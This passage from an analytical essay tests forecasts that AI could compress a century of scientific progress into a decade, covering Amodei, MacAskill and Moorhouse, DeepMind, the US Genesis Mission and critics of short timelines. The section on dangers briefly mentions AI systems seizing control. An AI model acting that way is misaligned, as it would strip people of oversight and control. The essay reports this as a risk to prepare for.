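| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most conditions, such as depression and schizophrenia | New drugs, finer measurement of neurons, lessons from AI, better behavioural therapy | Conditions rooted in the structure of the brain |
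| Lifespan | Doubled, to about 150 years | Life expectancy nearly doubled in the last century | Uncertainty about whether it has happened |

Amodei says that he used no rigorous method for this list and that the details will almost certainly prove wrong. He estimated what scientists would achieve in the next 50 to 100 years without AI's help, then compressed that progress into 5 to 10 years. Each entry therefore depends on a guess about unaided progress and a guess about the speedup, and will be wrong if either guess is far off.

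The guesses about what science would achieve without AI vary in quality. The one for infections is well supported, since vaccines and antibiotics have already beaten many of them. For mental illness there is no trend to extend, and Amodei says he is not an expert on psychiatric disease, though he once built probes for studying small groups of neurons. His predictions for cancer and lifespan can be checked, because he gives figures and says the predictions continue existing trends.

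### Cancer and lifespan against their trends

If death rates from cancer fall by 2% a year, the share that remains after $t$ years is $0.98^t$. That leaves 36% of today's rate after 50 years and 13% after 100. Amodei is therefore right that the current pace would eliminate most cancer deaths within a century, but it would not produce the 95% cut that he thinks possible. For that,

$$0.98^t = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148 \text{ years}.$$

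A perfect tenfold speedup would compress 148 years into about 15, which is longer than his window of five to ten years. The shortfall is not enormous, because a steady fall of 3% a year would reach a 95% reduction in a century, and better tools could well make the decline steeper. CAR-T, for instance, has already largely cured some types of leukaemia. But the prediction then depends on a faster decline than the one he cites.

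The 2% figure also reflects more than medical discovery. In many countries, part of the decline came from people giving up smoking, which faster laboratory work can't repeat. The figure measures only deaths, whereas Amodei expects a similar fall in the number of people who get cancer, and better treatment can reduce deaths without preventing any cases.

The lifespan claim has bigger problems. Amodei calls a second doubling, to 150, "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century. That is a gain of 35 years in 100, or about four months a year, the same rate Kurzweil gives for progress today. Another century at that rate would bring life expectancy to 110. Reaching 150 requires life expectancy to grow by a constant percentage rather than a constant number of years, and a single century is poor evidence for that.

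The type of gain matters even more. Life expectancy at birth is an average, so deaths in early childhood pull it down sharply. Imagine a population in which 40% of children die at age 1 and everyone else dies at 66. Life expectancy is

$$0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 66 = 40.$$

If medicine then saves all the children, the average rises to 66, even though adults live no longer than before. In real populations adults gained years as well, but child survival supplied much of the twentieth-century increase, and it can't do so again in rich countries, where nearly every child already survives. A second doubling would have to come almost entirely from people living far into what is now extreme old age, and an average of 150 would be 28 years more than the longest documented human life.

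Amodei knows that slowing ageing is a different task from preventing childhood disease. He defends the extrapolation by arguing that every smooth trend in something complex is made up of dissimilar parts, so scientists would probably find some way to continue this one. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some kind of progress, but it doesn't support a particular number.

His biological evidence is suggestive at best. He mentions drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, and turtles that live for 200 years. A drug that increased human life expectancy by 50% would raise it from 75 years to about 112. The turtles show that an animal can live for 200 years, but not that medicine could make a middle-aged person live that long. His most practical suggestion is to look for reliable biological signs of ageing, which would make trials faster.

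### A growth model that reaches the same speed

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a more quantitative case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, an organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Amodei reasons from particular discoveries, while they add up research effort, measured as the number of human researchers needed to do the same thinking. Their decade begins at what they call parity, when AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers together.

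*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that parity is likely within two decades of 2025 and could come much sooner. Forethought's summary of the paper says that the acceleration "may well begin before the decade is out". But if parity came at the end of the two decades, the compressed century would finish around 2055, so the paper supports a 2035 date only if parity is very close.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast AI research effort is growing by multiplying two trends: the falling cost of running a model of a given ability, and the growing stock of chips available for running models. Developers increase the computing power in their largest training runs by about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms make each unit of it about three times as effective. Effective training power therefore grows more than tenfold a year, and they estimate that running costs fall at about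 the same rate. Prices support this estimate. Customers paid $20 per million tokens (fragments of text) for GPT-3.5 in late 2022, and less than three years later they could use a better model for about $0.04. The stock of chips grows about 2.5 times a year, so each year companies could run about 25 times (10 × 2.5) as many AI researchers as the year before. The supply of human researchers grows by 4% a year at most.

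MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the AI growth rate as 600 times the human one, dividing 2,400% a year by 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, since at these rates AI research effort doubles in about two and a half months and human effort in nearly 18 years. Both ratios are large, but they assume that 25 times as many AI researchers do 25 times as much useful thinking, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call reasonable but open to disagreement.

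They then work out how much effort a century of progress in a decade would take, using a standard formula from growth economics:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A/A$ is its growth rate, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$, set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so doubling their number raises the speed of progress by only about 68%. The exponent $\beta$, set at 2.4, accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances. When research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by $0.75 \times 4\% / 2.4 = 1.25\%$ a year.

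To speed up progress tenfold immediately, effort would have to increase by a factor of $10^{1/0.75}$, or about 21.5. It would then have to grow by 40% a year to maintain that speed as ideas became harder to find, increasing by another factor of about 29 over ten years. The total increase would be roughly 620-fold, or a little under one doubling a year.

| Research effort over ten years | Increase |
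|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress | About 600-fold |
| Needed after an allowance for experiments and equipment | 10,000-fold |
| Expected after parity, conservative scenario | 10 million-fold |
| Expected after parity, aggressive scenario | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative scenario, training runs stop growing once parity is reached, and algorithmic progress and growth in the chip supply are both slower than they are now. AI effort still grows fivefold a year, and the formula yields more than 300 years of progress in ten years. The aggressive scenario adds a feedback loop in which AI keeps improving its own software. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a loop has a roughly even chance of speeding up AI progress.

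The margins are wide enough that modest errors in the growth rates hardly matter. The main dispute is whether thinking can replace experiments. The formula models research as thought alone, and the extra factor of ten allowed for experiments and equipment is an assumption unsupported by data.

In a footnote, they try a more pessimistic formula suggested by the economist Phil Trammell. It assumes that extra researchers gradually run out of useful work and have to wait for experiments, so progress rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Multiplying effort by ten million then raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the starting rate. They concede that under this formula the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear", especially since the formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

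The result may be weaker still, because growth would reach 19.6% only at the end of the decade, once effort had risen ten million-fold. If effort grew fivefold each year, the average speedup over the decade would be about seven times, which would produce roughly 70 years of progress. That would still be extraordinary, but the more pessimistic formula lowers the result from comfortably more than a century of progress to less than a century.

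MacAskill and Moorhouse have good replies. With so much AI thinking available, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years designing a single experiment, and they could reuse old data or run simulations instead. They also point out that a century's worth of progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could make up for slower subjects, "even if there were no progress at all in medicine". This supports their conclusion but not Amodei's, because they expect drug development to be one of the slower fields. They could be entirely right about technology as a whole even if most of the cures he predicts failed to appear on time.

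Other AI researchers are less confident about the timing. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked them what would follow once machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of dramatically faster technological progress within two years, and an 80% chance within 30. Respondents split almost evenly on the argument that AI doing nearly all research would create a feedback loop, making progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. The answers had barely changed since 2016. The respondents know AI better than they know laboratories or drug trials, so their answers are better evidence about the feedback loop than about biology.

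### Too fast for institutions

MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to prepare for this speed more than celebrate it. They use "grand challenges" to mean critical decisions and dangers that the speed would bring, not unsolved problems such as cancer.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the danger of such rapid progress by compressing the history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People would still think and negotiate at their usual speed, so the decade would be like living through the ordinary century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

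The dangers they list include AI systems that seize control, engineered pathogens, and swarms of insect-sized drones. They also worry about tyranny. Dictators today need soldiers and officials to obey them, but an automated army would remove that check, and loyal AI could keep a regime's values in place for a very long time. They don't think people can leave all of this to a well-behaved superintelligence, since some of the dangers would arrive first and treaties can take years to negotiate.

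Some of their remedies, such as mandatory safety testing before companies release new systems, would deliberately slow progress. A society that heeded their warnings might therefore choose to make a century of progress in twenty years instead of ten, and the medical roadmaps don't account for that choice.

### What Amodei has changed since 2024

Amodei addressed the dangers of powerful AI in an essay published on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

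Amodei keeps the same definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, but his dates have moved a little. He writes that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. Counting 5 to 10 years from 2027 or 2028 gives 2032 to 2038, compared with 2031 to 2036 from the earliest date in his first essay. He adds in a footnote that many of powerful AI's effects on society, good and bad, may take a few years longer than the technology. His example is jobs, but the same lag would presumably apply to hospitals.

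He still thinks the world will "likely" get a century of scientific and economic progress in a decade. A decade is the slow end of his original range, but elsewhere in the essay he mentions a century of medical progress in "a few years", so he probably didn't mean to revise the range.

He now gives much more weight to AI that improves AI, which he mentioned only in a footnote in 2024. He reports that AI writes much of Anthropic's code, and says that in one to two years a generation of AI might build its successor on its own. This mainly affects how soon powerful AI arrives, and does little to shorten a mouse experiment after that.

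Amodei also considers rapid progress in biology a risk in itself. He worries, for example, that attempts to make people more intelligent could also make them less stable or more power-seeking. Misuse is a more immediate concern. *Dario Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology"* (2026), a post from the University of Virginia, describes how a capable model could guide a malicious or reckless person through the practical difficulties that once stopped them from making a biological weapon. A virtual biologist would need much the same skill to get a cancer experiment working, so if companies restrict it, some legitimate researchers will probably lose access too.

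In January, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he was calling on AI companies to coordinate on the pace of progress.

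## Targets set field by field: Google DeepMind and the US Genesis Mission

Amodei, MacAskill and Moorhouse start their forecasts from the arrival of very general AI. Demis Hassabis and the United States government start from particular problems, such as designing a drug or licensing a reactor, and ask what AI built for each problem could do. Much of this work can go ahead before such general AI exists, so a delay in its arrival would disrupt their schedules less.

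### AlphaFold as a precedent

Hassabis uses AlphaFold as his main evidence that an old problem can be solved quickly. He and Manyika estimate that determining the 200 million protein structures it predicted would have taken about a billion years of PhD time, at five years per structure.

The arithmetic is correct but overstates the benefit, since nobody would have paid for most of those structures one at a time. The stronger point is that a narrow program solved, without AGI, a problem that had gone unsolved for 50 years.

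Whether AI can solve the next problem the same way depends on how much it resembles protein folding. Biologists had already worked out about 170,000 protein structures, which gave AlphaFold a large and consistent set of right answers to learn from. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs the Genesis Mission, similarly looks for problems with "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model keeps improving as it gets bigger and trains on more data (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*). Gil added that some problems lack the right data and others need AI methods that don't exist yet.

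Drug design is a worse fit for AI than protein folding. AlphaFold trained on about 170,000 protein structures. Companies have tested far fewer drugs than that in people, and they keep many of the results private, so a program that predicts whether a molecule will damage the liver has much less data to train on.

### The steps after AlphaFold

Hassabis's next step is an AI system that handles the rest of drug design: inventing the compound, checking that it isn't toxic, and giving it the other properties a safe drug needs. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he said on the podcast 20VC that he expected the system to be working within five to ten years, which is 2031 to 2036 counting from 2026. If it took the full ten years, it would be finished slightly after the date by which, according to CBS News, he thought the end of disease could be within reach.

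Hassabis then has to convince regulators. He thinks the "real revolution" will come once "maybe a dozen or so" AI-designed drugs have gone through the whole existing process. Regulators could then compare the models' predictions for those drugs with what happened in patients. If the predictions were good, he expects regulators could drop some steps, such as animal testing, and speed up the trials that establish the right dose.

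Hassabis gives no date for this, and it seems unlikely to happen early. The first dozen drugs must go through trials at roughly today's pace, because their results are the evidence for going faster. If they all entered trials in 2027 and took seven years, regulators would have the full record in 2034, and any faster rules would help only later drugs. In 2026, Isomorphic Labs, his drug company, was still preparing for its first trials. Hassabis also suggests using AI to match patients to drugs by their genes, which could help sooner by making more trials succeed under the present rules.

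The next step after drug design is the virtual cell. Even if an engine designs a molecule that blocks a protein perfectly, its users still need to know what blocking that protein does to the rest of the cell. The five-to-ten-year estimate covers only the drug design engine. Hassabis has given only loose dates for the last step, "solving all disease". He told CBS News in 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in about a decade, and elsewhere he has said only "one day".

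### How officials drew up the Genesis list

AlphaFold also depended on public money. Brookhaven, an Energy Department national laboratory, started the archive that became the Protein Data Bank, according to *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. The Genesis Mission is partly an attempt to repeat that success deliberately. The department is combining federal datasets, supercomputers, AI models and robotic laboratories into one platform, and the National Science Foundation is spending $100 million on datasets intended to work like the protein archive, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

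*Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, published in the Federal Register, gave the Energy Secretary 60 days to propose at least 20 challenges covering six areas, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The White House science adviser then had 30 days to review the list and coordinate an expanded version that included other agencies' ideas. The Energy Department published 26 challenges in February 2026. The list grew to 33 in July, when NASA, the health, defence and transport departments, and other agencies joined.

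IFP found that most of the original 26 challenges came from projects already under way at the national laboratories. The nuclear challenge, for example, builds on Idaho National Laboratory's work with digital twins, which are computer models that copy a real machine or process. This is a sensible way to start quickly, since the staff, data and equipment are already there, but it also means that the list partly reflects what the laboratories happened to be doing. In the foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of proposals, IFP argues that AI won't automatically solve the most important problems first, and that governments should pay for the ones that markets neglect.

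The drug challenge comes closest to that ideal. It singles out rare diseases, about 95% of which have no viable treatment, in part because each has too few patients for a company to recover its costs. The challenge wasn't on the February list, so the ten years for halving development time may start in July 2026, which would move the deadline from late 2035 to mid-2036.

### Targets with and without numbers

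The U.S. Department of Energy's July list has a few firm numbers, but only the drug challenge combines a number with a deadline.

| Challenge | Target | Deadline | Starting point given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug development | Time halved, number of treatments doubled | Ten years | "Over a decade" per drug |
| Nuclear power | Schedules at least twice as fast, operating costs down by more than 50% | None | None |
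| Electricity grid | Decisions 20 to 100 times faster, cost and reliability at least 10% better | None | None |
| Nuclear cleanup | A "significant" reduction in the bill | 2040 | $540 billion |
| New materials | Months to a few years to reach the market | None | "Many years to decades" |
| Fusion power | None | None | None |
| Autonomous laboratories | None | None | None |
| Predicting living systems | None | None | None |

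The last two gaps matter because other goals depend on them. Officials expect autonomous laboratories to test drug candidates and materials, with software choosing the experiments and robots carrying them out. "Predicting living systems" is the government's nearest equivalent to the virtual cell. If either is late, the drug target becomes harder to meet, but nobody has said how long a delay would cause it to be missed.

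Gil has supplied some dates himself. Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that he wants quantum computers that aren't prone to errors by 2028 and commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s. The fusion target spans a decade, so a plant that opened in 2039 would still meet it.

The nuclear target is clearer, but its cost goal covers only operating costs. Construction accounts for most of the cost of electricity from a new reactor, so halving operating costs would cut the price by much less than half. IFP still considers the target a good example because Congress could check whether it had been met. It objects that Genesis has too few targets like this and too many challenges overall. Trump's order compared Genesis to the Manhattan Project, which, as IFP notes, had one goal.

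### Halving against a tenfold speedup

For the programme as a whole, Gil wants to double the productivity and impact of American research and development, which costs about a trillion dollars a year, within a decade (Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) quotes him). That is far less than Amodei predicts. If research productivity rose smoothly from its present level to twice that level over ten years, the total progress, measured in years at today's pace, would be

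$$\int_0^{10} 2^{t/10}\,dt = \frac{10}{\ln 2} \approx 14.4.$$

Scientists would make about 14 years of progress in ten years, whereas Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten. If a drug takes ten years to develop, halving that time would cut it to five years, and a tenfold speedup would cut it to one.

The grid target looks like an exception, since decisions 20 to 100 times faster would exceed even Amodei's figure. If a grid operator needs two years to decide whether a new power plant can connect, the decision would take about five weeks at 20 times the speed and about one week at 100 times. Yet officials expect these much faster decisions to improve cost and reliability by only perhaps 10%, presumably because somebody still has to build the lines.

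The Department of Energy's aims aren't always this restrained. Its fact sheet *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* describes the aim as cutting the time to a solution "from years to months", which would be roughly a tenfold reduction, but gives no deadline.

Governments have also cut development times by much more than half before. IFP's foreword cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped produce a Covid-19 vaccine in nine months, more than ten times the usual speed. But conditions were unusually good, because scientists had worked on mRNA vaccines for decades, the government paid for manufacturing before it knew the trial results, and the virus was spreading so fast that trials could quickly show whether a vaccine worked. Few of these conditions apply to a rare disease with 500 patients.

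Halving the time per drug would not by itself double the number of drugs, although officials present one as leading to the other. An industry that starts 100 projects a year, of which 10 succeed, will deliver 10 drugs a year whether each project takes five years or ten, apart from a temporary rise in output when the time shortens. Output would double only if companies used the time and money they saved to start 200 projects a year, or if a larger share succeeded. Better AI might help with both, but these improvements are separate from speed.

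### Money and progress in the first year

The American Institute of Physics noted that the order committed no money. The Department of Energy made its first awards in December 2025, giving $320 million for the platform, partly through programmes that had opened in 2024. In July 2026 it chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 proposals. In October it added 12 larger awards worth $159 million, including one for a digital twin of SPARC, a fusion demonstration device, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That brought the first year's total to 297 projects.

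Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to AI models and similar help. But both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office. A Senate draft in November included about $468 million for Genesis-related work. "We are limited by funding", Gil said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. He has also disputed reports that his office is diverting money from other research, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). If those reports were right, a fair measure of the programme's benefits would have to subtract what the other research would have found.

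The order directed the department to try to demonstrate a working platform on at least one challenge within 270 days, or by late August 2026. At a summit in July, officials showed a video of the platform after several delays, and some in the audience were disappointed that it was pre-recorded (FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*). In the video, researchers used one account to access several AI models, simulation tools and laboratory datasets. In November, Gil said that preparing data for AI still required a "huge amount of effort" and that upgrades to scientific instruments were unfinished.

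All of this is preparation, which is reasonable after one year. But the drug target leaves only about five years from the July list to get the faster methods ready, because a medicine that takes five years to develop must enter development by mid-2031 to reach patients in mid-2036.

### Who will measure the result

The order requires the Energy Secretary to report to the President once a year, and the first report was due on 24 November 2026. Each report must describe the platform, its users, its partnerships, and results such as "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". The order doesn't require the Secretary to publish the report, compare results with a baseline, or bring in an outside evaluator. AlphaFold faced a much harder test in the CASP contest, where outsiders did the scoring.

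Officials also review the list of challenges every year. That lets them learn from experience, but they can drop a target before anyone checks whether it was met. The February list included a target to cut the time spent on planning and paperwork at hazardous nuclear facilities by 50%. The July list does not, although officials may have moved some of the work into another challenge.

Even the drug target, the most precise of them, is ambiguous. The Food and Drug Administration's main drug centre approved 37 new drugs in 2022 and 55 in 2023, so doubling could mean 74 or 110 a year, depending on the starting year. The challenge also heavily emphasises finding new uses for existing drugs. A new use can help patients as much as a new molecule, but if officials count new uses as new treatments, the total will be much easier to double.

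"Productivity and impact" is even harder to measure. If the department counted scientific papers per dollar, AI could double the figure by making papers cheaper to write. Even if a good measure doubled by 2035, Genesis could have contributed very little. Companies carry out most American research and are adopting AI anyway, and the agencies' $5 billion is about half a percent of what the country spends on research in a single year. To isolate the effect of Genesis, evaluators would need to compare funded projects with similar ones that were rejected. The department has plenty of those, since it received more than 5,000 proposals. IFP recommends a simpler check, in which Congress would insist on clear, measurable goals before adding money and then ask for progress reports as the work goes on.

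## The case that the timelines are too short

Some critics of the roadmaps doubt that anything like powerful AI will exist soon. Others accept that it might, but still expect the cures, cheap energy and wealth to take decades. Different evidence would change each group's mind.

Doubts about when powerful AI will arrive weaken only the roadmaps with calendar dates, such as Wissner-Gross and Diamandis's, because Amodei counts from its arrival. These doubts are also fairly easy to test, because an AI system that did a researcher's job unaided for weeks would go a long way toward refuting them. But people who expect slow results even from powerful AI disagree with Amodei directly, and test scores won't settle that disagreement because these skeptics would want to see approved drugs, healthier patients or higher productivity.

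The arguments below are mostly about slow results. Few of the people making them think that AI has stopped improving.

### Working technology takes decades to spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide AI progress into stages in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which can require new laws, new habits and changes in how companies are organized. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that invention is fast, but they think most benefits come from the later stages, whose pace depends on how quickly people and institutions change.

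"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity, so it predicts that AI will change the economy profoundly. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors had little visible effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. If AI took as long, counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, its main economic benefits would appear around 2060.

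Mistakes in medicine hurt people, which gives the field an extra reason to move slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected in testing were ones doctors had already spotted. A more capable AI might avoid that mistake, but a hospital would still have to try it on real patients to find out.

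Self-driving cars face the same difficulty. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo's cars, which took about 20 years to develop, with DeepMind's AlphaZero, which became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Both improved through practice, but Waymo's cars had to practise on roads, where an error could kill someone. Drug testing carries a similar risk, while mathematics, like chess, can be practised without it.

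Narayanan and Kapoor also think people exaggerate how fast AI is spreading. A survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after those models came out. The share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. All these figures are from 2025 or earlier, so they cover early adoption and can't show how quickly AI will spread later.

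In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence, forecast the years up to 2026. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say he was mostly wrong about the direction of the social effects, which he conceded. He is only one forecaster, but his record suggests that someone can predict AI's abilities well and still be wrong about its effects on society.

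Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about what happens after invention, so they told readers not to adopt it merely because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them, and not to abandon it after the next breakthrough. That is consistent, but it makes the argument hard to refute. They do predict specifically that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction is narrower than it sounds, because they discount experiments in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly. An AI that was far better than human fundraisers might therefore not count against them.

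Neither prediction tests the claim about diffusion, since AI could beat every election forecaster while hospitals still took 20 years to adopt it. A better test would be whether most hospitals routinely used a new kind of medical AI within, say, three years of its invention. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, repeatedly building better versions of itself. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to that. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 implies a very different view.

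Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, treats self-improvement as central to the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving itself. Their reply is convincing when the obstacle is a law that requires a safety trial, but less so when better technology could avoid the obstacle, as a single-dose malaria vaccine might.

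Optimists can also point out that a new AI model can reach hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release, whereas electricity needed wires and new machines. The guide grants that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but people still need time to change how they work. Even a hostile reviewer, the blogger oliviahelens, thinks in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the two are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognizable in 2035. She objects that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did, but that could be true without bringing any of the roadmaps' dates closer.

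### Biology needs faster experiments and better measurements

In biology, the first delay comes in the laboratory, before there is anything to adopt. McCarty responded to Amodei within weeks in *Levers for Biological Progress*, published by Asimov Press in November 2024. He shares Amodei's hopes and writes that this could be the best century in human history, but he thinks Amodei passed too quickly over the tools biologists would need first. McCarty considers only work on cells, which should be among the easier parts of medicine to speed up, and leaves out animal tests and clinical trials.

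Nearly every experiment in molecular biology involves cloning DNA, which means copying a piece of DNA, pasting it into a loop and putting the loop into living cells. This takes up to a week. Human cells then divide only about once a day, and diseases such as Alzheimer's take decades to develop. McCarty's remedies vary a lot in how far along they are:

| Obstacle | Position in 2024 | Possible improvement |
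|---|---|---|
| Growing DNA inside bacteria | *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes | Faster-growing strains, another species that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or no living cells at all |
| Making DNA to order | About $0.10 per base (one letter of DNA), with no fall since 2020 | New methods that cut the price another hundredfold |
| Watching a cell change | Most methods give a single snapshot | Sampling RNA, the cell's working copies of its genes, without killing the cell |
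| Mapping the wiring of a mouse brain | An estimated 17 years and $10 billion | E11 Bio, a non-profit, hopes to do it for under $100 million |
| Growing unfamiliar microbes | Most don't grow in laboratories | A model from the non-profit Cultivarium predicts the right oxygen level with 92% accuracy and temperature with 73% |

Some of these changes would help less than they appear to. McCarty estimates that faster bacteria, or cloning without bacteria, would save a day or two. Cutting a procedure from seven days to five lets a laboratory do 1.4 times as many rounds in a year, far short of ten times as many.

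Cheaper DNA could matter more, because it would let biologists run more experiments at once. To make a protein of 1,000 amino acids, they need a DNA molecule of 3,000 bases, which costs about $300 at ten cents a base. If the price fell a hundredfold, that molecule would cost $3, and a team that can now afford DNA for 100 designs could afford it for 10,000. That would support Amodei's forecast, since his tenfold speedup relies on AI pursuing many discoveries in parallel.

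Biologists also don't know enough about cells to replace experiments with computer models. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, but hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes have unknown functions. McCarty says biologists can't even reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in *E. coli*. More complex organisms are harder to predict. When scientists deleted an important gene called *Akt1* in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal, probably because related proteins took over its function.

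A virtual cell would have to predict experimental results, and the data to train it must come from experiments that are still slow and expensive. McCarty calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because AI would speed up the experiments but needs better experiments before it can be much use.

He also doubts that robots will take over laboratory work soon. He quotes Sam Rodriques, who ran a laboratory at the Crick Institute in London and spent six months finding out why a project there kept failing. A chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To catch that, a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that shouldn't be there.

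McCarty doesn't say what result would prove him wrong, but if a model trained on existing data could reliably answer questions like the one about his plant gene, better measurements would matter less than he thinks. Amodei accepts the same obstacles and disagrees mainly about the order of events. He expects AI to invent the better tools, while McCarty wants biologists to start building them now so that AI has data to learn from. McCarty adds that these problems can be solved without AI, though it would probably help. If he is right, the compressed century could still happen, but its first few years might be spent collecting data.

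McCarty ends by doubting that biology's biggest challenge is technical. His example is Sub1 rice, which survives up to two weeks of flooding, whereas normal rice dies after about three days. When the seeds were first distributed in South Asia, many farmers couldn't get them because other farmers refused to trade with certain castes or communities.

### The hardest task to automate sets the pace

Economists call the general version of this argument the weak-link theory, or the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals on the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 1986 the seals became brittle in cold weather and leaked, and the shuttle exploded, however well its other parts worked. Similarly, a company with free and perfect software can still produce only as much as its factories, staff and suppliers allow.

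Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, discusses AI's effect on growth in an article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post by the journal's managing editor, Jones starts from the fact that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

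Working with Christopher Tonetti, Jones has also tried to put numbers on the effect. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, begin with an extreme case in which machines become infinitely good at some share $s$ of the economy's work while everything else stays the same. Total output then rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. If it is below 1, every task is essential, and infinite amounts of some tasks still produce finite output. The table applies the formula to software, which is about 2% of the American economy, and to cognitive labour, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of it.

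| Elasticity | Gain from infinitely good software | Gain from infinitely good cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti's choice) | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

At Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of substitution between tasks, the gains are very small. But with an elasticity of 0.75, the economy would more than triple, so relying on the small estimates requires confidence that tasks are such poor substitutes for one another. Jones and Tonetti mark their numbers as preliminary, and they give 18% where the formula yields 19%.

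This calculation also leaves the other two thirds of the economy unchanged. Jones and Tonetti therefore built a second model, in which machines gradually take over more tasks, including research, and the resulting ideas speed up automation. If automation continues at its past pace, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income would then become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task.

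Even the fast version falls well short of the yearly doubling or tripling of output that Wissner-Gross imagined for the early 2030s. But the slow version relies on some unreliable measurements. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over in the past, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If ChatGPT overstated the rate of automation by a factor of two, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

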